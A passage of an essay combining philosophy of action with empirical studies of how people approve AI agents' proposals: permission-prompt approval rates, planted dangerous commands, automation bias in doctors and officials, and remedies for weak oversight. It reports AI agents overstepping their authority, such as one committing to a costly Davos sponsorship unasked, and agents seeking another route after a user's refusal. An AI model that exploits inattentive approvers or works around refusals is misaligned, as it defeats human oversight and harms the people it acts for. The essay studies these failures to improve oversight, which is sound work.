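A defender of the tool view can answer that the clerk has made the goal hers and could stop caring about it or resign, whereas the accounts system has no life outside the task. The difference seems real, but it bears more on whether the system can be responsible than on whether it does anything. The tool view is most plausible for software that fills in a form by fixed rules, and harder to defend for a system that, after a refusal, finds another way to make the same payment.

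### How one payment can be two agents' doing

"It was Dana's act" and "it was the system's act" can both be true. When Ann sells Ben a house, one transaction is both Ann's selling and Ben's buying, and neither of them did half of it.

The way government offices divide decisions is closer to Dana's case. Suppose an official studies an application to open a quarry. She drafts a refusal because the lorries would endanger children at a village school, and the minister signs it. The minister refused the application, which the official had no power to do, but the official chose the reason, which the minister may not have thought of.

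How much the decision reflects the minister's judgement depends on what else he would have signed. If he would just as readily have signed an approval, or a refusal based on dust, the judgement in the letter is almost entirely the official's. But an official who has worked for him for years may draft only what she expects him to sign, so his views shape the letter before he reads it.

Dana is in the minister's position and the system is in the official's, but an important difference is that the official is certainly an agent. The official meant to protect the children, and she can explain herself to an inquiry. If the system is only a tool, the only act is Dana's, and the system's output is something she used. The act can belong to both only if something like the minimal view or List's view is right.

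Even then, Dana and the system have not necessarily acted together. Yao sets out Bratman's five conditions for shared activity: the parties each intend that they do the thing together, their plans interlock, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The minister and the official could meet these conditions. Yao holds that current AI systems imitate cooperation well enough for users to treat them as partners, but do not form shared intentions. So if both Dana and the system acted, they probably did separate things that resulted in one payment.

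### A contrastive test

To tell the two contributions apart, it helps to be precise about what needs explaining. List, citing Miller's work on explanation, notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. For approvals, there are two questions to ask:

1. *Why was this done at all?*
2. *Why was this done and not something else?*

In each case, we can look for whatever would have changed the outcome if it had been different.

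Money left the company because Dana approved the payment. If she had refused, none would have. The system's proposal fixed the payee and the amount. In version B, if the system had proposed sending £4,800 to the supplier's old account, Dana would very probably have approved that, and the system would have sent it.

Version A is less clear. The proposal still fixed the payee and the amount, but Dana would have refused it if the file had looked wrong. Her judgement is therefore part of the reason this proposal went through and a clumsier forgery would not have.

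We can also apply the test to a case where nobody approved the action. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman's request explains why the agent was negotiating with anyone in Davos, but it took the agent's own choices to produce a sponsorship instead of a meeting. If the agent had asked him first and he had agreed, his approval would have explained why the commitment was made, but the idea would still have come from the agent.

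The test does not show whether each answer identifies an agent. If Dana had tossed a coin to choose between two accounts, how it landed would explain the payee, but the coin would not have acted. To get from "the proposal explains the payee" to "the system chose the payee", we still need a view about what it takes to act.

It also doesn't settle how far back to trace the explanation. The system proposed the new account because a fraudster had supplied it, so the fraudster's choice may best explain the payee, with the system passing that choice on much as Dana did. The system's own contribution is clearer when it had real discretion, such as over which of forty invoices to pay first.

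The two answers can also be hard to separate. Suppose the system has learned that Dana rejects part-payments, so it proposes only full ones. The company then pays the whole sum because the system proposed it, but the system proposed it because of Dana's past refusals. She has therefore influenced the amount even if she approves this invoice without reading it.

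## How often is an approval a real decision?

Dana's approval looks the same in the log whether she studied the invoice or clicked after two seconds. A company's overall approval rate is little more informative. If 97 of every 100 proposals are sound, a perfect approver approves 97% of them, but so does someone who rejects three in every hundred at random. To tell such approvers apart, researchers have planted bad proposals, or bad advice, and counted how many people turned them down. The share who did ranged from about one in twenty to about three in four, depending on the task, the person, what the prompt showed and how many requests came before.

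### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for single prompts, so they are capable of saying no. But the gap reflects more than attention. A plan is in ordinary language and gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that she wants a step changed. Most single commands give even a careful user no reason to refuse.

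Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

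The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester also saw only one planted prompt, so the study can't show whether 14% of people are reliably careful or everyone is careful 14% of the time. An employer could find reliably careful people and have them do the approving, but if everyone is careful only 14% of the time, even the best approver would usually say yes by reflex. The fall from 17% to 5% is also weak evidence because it compares different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

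Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automated check, and a poor human score supported that decision. This doesn't suggest that the count is wrong, but the company chose the setting, and a different one might have produced more refusals.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

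Two experiments with other kinds of people found more refusals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the requests that broke a restriction.

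These sessions were short and full of bad requests. Someone who sees a suspicious request every second or third time has good reason to keep checking, but a programmer may go days without seeing one. Some of the approvals in Yan's study may also have been good decisions. The action people approved most often, at 88%, was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

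### How informative is a yes?

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them dangerous, and the approver says yes to 97% of the safe ones. The table applies the three refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Dangerous proposals refused | Stopped | Approved | Dangerous share of everything approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.86% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.89% |
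| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.98% |

A proposal has a 1% chance of being dangerous before anyone reviews it, and a 0.89% chance after a typical tester approves it. Late in a session, approval lowers the chance only to 0.98%. An auditor who learns that a person approved a payment therefore learns almost nothing about whether the payment was sound.

Approval is weak evidence that a command is safe, because people approve dangerous commands (86.4%) nearly as often as commands in general (97%). The 97% comes from real users at work and the 86.4% from paid testers, but this difference has little effect on the conclusion. Even if the testers would have approved every safe command, their approval would lower the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.87%.

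Refusals are more informative. The approver in this example refuses about 30 safe proposals and 1.4 dangerous ones, so a refused proposal is more than four times as likely as an average one to be dangerous. But a refusal may not be final. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another path after a user denies permission. If the agent proposes an equally dangerous alternative and the approver's second answer is independent of her first, she has less than a 2% chance of refusing both.

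### Approving in advance

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5%, the rule covers any command. Another 43% have let the agent run anything in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a short Python script can delete a folder or upload it. About 62% have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

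Blanket permission can lead to serious problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about how agents handled files. Of these, 80 involved users who had turned on a mode that approves everything. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

A standing permission can be a deliberate approval. A programmer who considers whether her agent should ever need to ask before running the tests, and decides that it shouldn't, has weighed that type of action on its merits, though not any particular instance of it. One might even hope that people decide better this way, since they can think once, calmly, before the work begins.

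Yan's test did not support this hope. A second group of 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, against 40% in the group that had to approve everything. For reading private messages, the figures were 74% and 35%.

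The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count, which could explain part of this gap but not all of it. Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those bought an unrequested airport lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, that is 54% of the group, compared with 32% of those who had to approve everything. A more serious limit is that Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported high control under every arrangement, including the one that protected them least.

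### Experts with time to think

Psychologists studied deference to machines long before AI agents existed. Research on aviation first described automation bias, and the classic experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka and colleagues. According to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

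Recent trials show a similar effect in doctors, who had relevant expertise and no queue to clear. A doctor who takes advice on a diagnosis can give any answer she likes, so she is not quite an approver. But like Dana, she has to notice when the machine is wrong and do something else.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of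 cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the flawed group's cases also came with good advice, so the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was presumably larger than these averages. Participants had more than twelve minutes per case, so approval fatigue probably doesn't explain the effect, which looks like automation bias alone.

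In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these numbers to practice, because the system was simulated.

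A large trial with a real system found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help. Under the trial's strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction harmed the diagnosis in 12 readings. That is 0.2% of all readings, but a tenth of those with a wrong prediction, which is the more relevant figure. Even so, the pathologists did far better than the radiologists. So competent people don't inevitably adopt a machine's errors, and how often they do so in one setting is a poor guide to how often they will in another.

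### Code review as output doubled

Experiments can show whether people catch a particular error, but not how they adapt over months as proposals multiply. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague would ordinarily review before it joins the shared code.

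The company reached its goal after ten months. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. In effect, the amount of careful reviewing each person did stayed fixed as the workload grew. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

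A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read every line and found nothing to say. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. The lost comments may have been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught those problems instead. It may also be too early to tell, because many defects don't lead to a reversal.

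People also seem to look harder at code when they know AI wrote it. At this company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all, so the average reviewer may be fairly careful, but only with the changes she does look at.

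### Officials and risk scores

Public officials often receive a score from an algorithm and may depart from it. In Spain, a system called VioGén estimates the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner, and police can raise the score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials were still giving about the same figure a decade later. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk.

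Like Claude Code's 97%, the 95% could reflect either rubber-stamping or real agreement. The killings show that the scores could be badly wrong, but not how many of the officers had weighed the evidence and agreed, or what a more careful officer would have seen at the time.

Records of what officials say to each other reveal more than agreement statistics do. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. A caseworker who ignores such a score and independently judges the risk to be moderate will still be counted as agreeing with it.

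Selective agreement is not always a good sign either. The participants in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* overrode algorithmic advice that the evidence contradicted, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Their own judgement affected the outcome, but it was partly prejudiced.

### What restores scrutiny

An obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask less often and about more important things. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, though nobody randomly assigned users to see plans or single commands. Yan's rule-setters also had fewer requests, and they approved more of the bad ones. But their requests were no larger or more meaningful than before, so asking less often may help only if the remaining requests give people something worth thinking about. Someone who approves a plan must still rely on the agent to carry it out as described.

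Showing people the consequences of an action has better experimental support. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals what the file contains. The researchers compared four prompts, with 20 people using each:

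- An ordinary prompt with a short description led people to approve 55% of the bad requests.
- Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%.
- Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%.
- Presenting the same facts with the combined consequence in one statement, linked to the evidence, reduced it to 24%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The last gain may have been due to chance, since its uncertainty interval included no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two fullest displays.

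Scrutiny also takes time and leads approvers to refuse more legitimate requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best one, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. If these rates held for the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example, an approver using the best prompt would let through 2.4 dangerous proposals instead of 5.5. But the approver would wrongly refuse about 140 safe ones instead of 82, and would need nine hours instead of four and a half. A company that sets Dana a quota of 400 an hour gives her nine seconds per proposal, which makes this level of scrutiny impossible.

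Having the system explain itself is less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, draws on experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources they could check or inconsistencies they could notice helped them tell the difference.

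But a source can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. Overall, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right and the system was wrong, she kept her answer 65% of the time. She kept it in 23 of 25 cases when she thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when she thought at least one did. The physicians had checked the citations, as a conscientious approver should, and the check persuaded them. Dana in version A could be misled in the same way by a well-forged letter.

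This experiment also bears on a popular proposal to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that aim to reduce overreliance by prompting people to reflect. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first and still gave up a correct answer about a third of the time, so answering first doesn't fully prevent overreliance. But because all of them answered first, the study can't show whether they would have done worse otherwise. For Dana, a prior judgement would mean something like looking up the supplier's account number herself before the screen showed her the agent's.

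Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a red, amber or green signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Half of the recommendations contained serious errors, and physicians who saw the note and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But it is unclear how much of the difference came from closer scrutiny. A physician who distrusted a recommendation because of a red signal may have thought harder about the case, or may simply have deferred to the three other models instead of ChatGPT.

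Finally, an organisation can measure how attentive its approvers are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a firm's claim to have a person approving each material action should fail if its logs show that approvers accept reflexively. Refusal rates and time spent are easy to log but are weak evidence by themselves. Participants who saw Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt took a median of 16 seconds and still approved most of the bad requests. An approver who knows that her employer counts refusals can refuse a few requests at random. Planted test cases are much harder to pass without reading the requests. Anthropic used them only to measure attention, so its study doesn't show whether people who expect occasional tests become more careful with real requests.

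Lumbroso suggests a test that an outsider could apply to a single approval. Every consequential choice should have a recorded condition that would have reversed it, so that someone else can check it. If Dana writes "approved because the supplier confirmed the new account by phone", her manager can call the supplier, and can add an unconfirmed account to next week's queue to see whether Dana stops it.

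## Is a rubber stamp still the approver's act?

In version B, Dana spends two seconds on the request before approving it, and £48,000 goes to a fraudster. She meant to click, but a small intentional act can have large effects that the person didn't intend. So we need to ask how much of what followed she did on purpose and how much merely resulted from her click.

Dana clicked to get the request off her screen, so her click was intentional at least as clearing the request. Having a reason makes it different from a knee jerk, even though people call such clicks reflexive. Anscombe imagines someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump. The face caused the movement without giving him a reason to make it. If a prompt had popped up under Dana's cursor just as she clicked on something else, she would have approved a payment without meaning to approve anything.

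### "Why did you pay that supplier?"

The fraud complicates the descriptions, so suppose the invoice is genuine and the supplier gets its money. Did Dana intentionally pay this supplier?

*Anscombe's Intention*, an essay from Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reprints Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. Similarly, Dana may know that she is approving a payment but not which one, because she did not read the screen, which was accurate. In that case, she approved a payment intentionally and paid this supplier unintentionally. By Davidson's standard, paying the supplier is still her act, because she did it by doing something on purpose.

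Now suppose she did take in the supplier's name and, when asked why she paid it, says that the system proposed the payment. With this answer she accepts the question "Why?", so by Anscombe's test she paid the supplier intentionally. But she could have given the same answer about any other supplier, which suggests that nothing about this one gave her a reason to pay it.

Paul illustrates the difference with two gardeners at Anscombe's pump who both know the water is poisoned. When asked why he is poisoning the household, one says he wants to be rid of them. The other says he didn't care about that and just wanted to earn his pay. It is natural to say the first gardener was aiming at the deaths, while the second foresaw them as a side effect. Dana's attitude to the supplier is like the second gardener's to the household, though much less sinister. She knows whom she is paying, but she is only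 trying to clear the queue.

Paul also shows that the "Why?" question is not enough to mark this difference. The second gardener could truthfully answer that he is poisoning them to earn his pay, because he has to fill the cistern and there is no other water. People also often disavow things they fully intended, so what someone would say about his action cannot settle what he did. Dana could make the opposite mistake. If her manager asks a week later why she paid the invoice, she can open the file, find good reasons and sincerely come to believe that they were her reasons at the time.

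### Would she have refused?

A different test ignores what the approver says and asks what she would have done if the proposal had been bad. It comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, the theory says that a person has the control responsibility requires if her action comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process actually produced the action, such as deliberation or habit, and it has to meet two conditions:

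- **Receptivity.** Across a range of other situations in which there was sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise that reason, and the situations in which she would do so form an understandable pattern.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one such situation, she would also act on the reason.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. You would presumably have seen that $5 million was too much. If you would have thought $5 million was too much but $6 million was not, your judgments would make no sense, and you would not count as receptive.

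Dana in version B may well pass. She would probably have stopped if the sum had been £48 million, or if her own name had appeared as the payee. Someone glancing at a payment notices gross oddities like these but not a changed account number, which was the one thing that mattered here.

Todd and Tognazzini's objection to the theory has the same structure. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours as one. The process behind the slap responds to reasons in general, so Tony passes the test, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible when he could not recognise the reason that applied. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that an adequate theory must at least require a person to be able to recognise the *actual* reason against what she is doing.

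Whether Dana meets this stricter requirement depends on how we describe the mechanism. A two-second glance would not have revealed that the account had changed, but she was also able to open the file and read it, and didn't. Fischer and Ravizza allow responsibility to trace back to an earlier choice. In version B, Dana made such a choice when she stopped opening files at some point in the hour, though she could have kept going.

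The test better shows whose judgement a payment reflects if we apply it to one fact at a time. We change a single detail of the proposal and ask whether the approver would have refused. If Dana would have refused to pay ten times the sum, her approval included a judgement, however rough, about the sum. If she would have approved the payment whatever the account number, her approval included no judgement about the account. By this measure, few approvals are pure rubber stamps, but even careful approvers rarely judge everything on the screen.

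### Four ways of not weighing a proposal

"Rubber stamp" covers approvals that have little in common except that a bad proposal would very probably have gone through.

Version B looks like habit. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the theory that people think either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. They cite early evidence that the quick mode dominates when people work with coding agents, and research showing that people don't easily switch to the slow mode mid-task. A habit can still be sensitive to what matters. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and brakes when a child steps into the road. But an approver forms the habit on hundreds of prompts that look alike and are nearly all harmless, and so comes to respond to a prompt's appearance and hardly at all to its content. Dana clears the request out of habit, but the payment to this particular account merely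 happens through her, because she would have approved almost anything that arrived in the same box.

In version C, the workload makes review impossible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests audits to find officials who approve AI recommendations too fast to be checking them. Such an audit would identify Dana, but slowing down would not let her check the payments, since she cannot open the records. She can refuse a payment, but she cannot tell which ones to refuse. She keeps payments moving at the rate her employer set. The judgement that money can leave the company practically unchecked is her employer's, though perhaps nobody made that judgement if whoever set the quota never considered how much time it left for checking.

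Wilful avoidance is a different case. Suppose Dana sees a notice that the bank details have changed and suspects that the file would reveal a problem. She doesn't open it, because she would then have to hold the payment and explain the delay. She can truthfully say she didn't know she was paying a fraudster, but only because she chose not to find out. Paul's second gardener is similar, except that he knows about the poison and Dana only suspects a problem. She intentionally paid into an account she had doubts about, and she avoided resolving those doubts. It would be too generous to say that the fraud merely happened through her, since she accepted the risk of it. She might have refused to pay if someone had shown her the evidence, but she made sure she didn't see it. Her approval therefore reveals more about her than a habitual one would.

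Finally, an approver may have good grounds for trusting the system. Suppose Dana checked 500 of its proposals by hand and found two trivial errors. She then decided to accept its proposals for established suppliers without opening the file. An observer could not tell her clicks from habitual ones. But if her manager asks why she paid an invoice, she can say she has checked the system and it matches invoices more accurately than she does. That gives her a reason to think the payment is correct, which the system's proposal alone would not. She is applying a rule she has thought about, though she still makes no judgement about the particular account.

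How good Dana's reason is depends on the system's record. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a track record can sometimes justify deferring to a system, but note that it can be hard to establish one. In hiring, for example, the employer may never learn whether the chosen candidate was the best. Mistakes with invoices are easier to detect, since unpaid suppliers complain. But the record also has to include the relevant kind of case. If all 500 invoices were genuine, Dana can learn almost nothing from them about what the system does with a forged one.

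### Deferring as a policy

When an approver trusts a system for good reasons, she may have made her real decision earlier, when she chose to defer to it. Similarly, a tenant who sets up a standing order pays the rent every month, even if he is asleep when the money leaves his account.

A standing order fixes the payee and the sum, but a policy of accepting whatever the system proposes fixes neither. Under that policy, Dana has decided to defer to the system, but not whom to pay or how much. The more her policy specifies, the more of each payment she has decided. If she accepts only payments below £5,000 to accounts the company has used for a year, she has decided a good deal about each payment.

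A policy also has to remain open to revision. Dana's trust in the system is still a judgement if she would start opening files again after hearing that another company using it had lost money to a forged invoice. Otherwise, her policy has become a habit, even if she can still recite her original reasons for it.

Standing permissions work in the same way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help run scientific computing. In its "approve" mode, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in her home directory, because an unprompted change to the agent's own settings could alter its permissions. A user who understands and accepts this arrangement has deliberately approved a type of action, as has the programmer who decides that her agent need not ask before running tests. A user who never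 looked at the arrangement has also deferred to the platform's developers, who chose when the agent must ask.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general account in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. Instead she sets an agenda beforehand that covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for whether the agenda protected what her role required her to protect, not for whether she foresaw the particular message that did the damage.

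This is the right question to ask about anyone who defers deliberately. But the same example shows that someone's own policy can have results she would not have chosen. The agent declines meetings for her when the slot is taken or the topic is minor, and each refusal is reasonable. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. She cares a great deal about her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it. Her agenda allowed it, so she has to answer for it, but neglecting students was not her judgement. It would start to become hers if she noticed the pattern in the record and left the agenda unchanged.

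### Susan's shortlist

Deference raises a further difficulty when a decision depends on values as well as facts. Zeiser argues that a person can make a decision that is not fully her own, and gives the example of Susan, a recruiter choosing among many applicants for one job at a large company. When Susan reads the applications herself, she aims for gender balance and diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. The choice is hers because it expresses what she values in a candidate on her company's behalf.

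To save time, Susan then starts using a tool that ranks the applicants and recommends the promising ones. She has a good general idea of how it works, but she does not know how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendations, the hire will reflect a weighting she has never considered. According to Zeiser, an attributability gap opens when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the decision-maker has not endorsed them as her own.

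This can happen even if the tool gets every fact about every candidate right, because it could still rank them by standards that Susan would reject.

Susan might happen to share the tool's standards. Zeiser argues that this coincidence is not enough, because the hire expresses her agency only if she had some insight into what the tool treats as valuable. He relates this to implicit bias, observing that biased behaviour belongs more clearly to someone who would endorse the bias if she were aware of it. I think the comparison counts against him. In that case Susan would endorse the tool's standards if she saw them, so by that criterion the decision should be hers.

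A better argument for Zeiser's conclusion is that Susan would have followed the tool even if it had weighed the candidates differently. Her values match the hire but didn't bring it about, just as a pupil can copy an answer that he would have reached himself.

Zeiser discusses three remedies, each with its limits.

One option is to show Susan the tool's values so that she can endorse or reject them. Current methods of explaining AI systems only partly achieve this. A heat map, for example, can show which part of an image influenced a model, but not whether it was reasonable for that part to matter. The problem is worse when a system learns from other people's past decisions. Zeiser describes a program that recommends the breast cancer treatment it predicts clinicians would choose. Its users cannot easily say why those treatments were good. He thinks it may be better to use systems that people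 can understand from the outset.

Seeing the tool's values would not help Susan much if she disagreed with them, so another remedy is to let her adjust them. This works best when she states her own priorities or picks them from a menu. If the tool infers her priorities from her past behaviour, she may again not know which values it is using.

The remaining option is a tool that supplies only information and leaves every value judgement to the user. For example, a system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor would decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But the information depends on values too, because developers have to choose what to measure, which data to collect and what would count as fair. Even if Dana's system showed her only that an invoice carries a 4% risk of fraud, someone would have had to decide which losses count as fraud and how to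 score suppliers with no history.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a related problem, "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes an evaluation such as a peer review and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Solving this problem would not necessarily close Zeiser's gap, because a reviewer might publicly stand behind a report without ever examining the values in it.

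### Why an approver needs the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue for a similar demand on different grounds. They ask when an approver deserves praise or blame, and start from the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions.

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a Black woman called April because an accredited hiring system advised it. The system was biased against her, and Herbert had no way of knowing. They argue that he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, although the rejection and the discrimination were the same act. An explanation could have changed this. If he had learned that her university, hobbies and postcode counted most, he might have recognised a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood, and become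 suspicious.

Their second argument concerns disagreement. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons are good but not conclusive, and he cannot tell which is true, so his choice to overrule the system or defer to it is arbitrary. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that without explanations, a human in the loop faces a dilemma, because the system's advice is pointless when it agrees with him, and he has no sound basis for choosing between its judgment and his own when it disagrees.

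The first half of the dilemma doesn't account for how agreement can be useful. If two people add up a column of figures separately and get the same total, each has more reason to trust it. The second half is more convincing, but it applies only to an approver who has formed her own view, and a habitual approver never gets as far as disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

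According to Baum, Mantel and colleagues, Herbert needs an explanation that gives the system's reasons, including what it treated as true, what it counted for or against April, and how heavily. He can then see whether he disagrees with the system about the facts or about what the facts show. Other kinds of explanation may leave this unclear. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert is told only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The system may have counted the bribe as evidence of bad character, or it may only have stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

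The first of two obstacles is that a system's stated reasons may not be what led to its recommendation, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that this happens. Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggest building a simpler, explainable model that closely imitates the original, but the imitation might still reach the same results for different reasons. If Dana approves a payment because of a plausible but false rationale, she still exercises her own judgement, but not about why the system chose that account.

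The other obstacle is that an explanation doesn't help someone who clicks before reading it. Still, access to reasons seems more useful than another signature. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes how assumptions, doubts and dissent can drop out of an analysis before it reaches the person who authorises a decision. It proposes that restoring her access to them, while she keeps the power to intervene, reduces risk more than adding nominal human approval. This is a hypothesis for researchers to test, but it fits version C, where a second approver with the same quota and the same locked records would add only a second click.

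### Trusted experts and careless drivers

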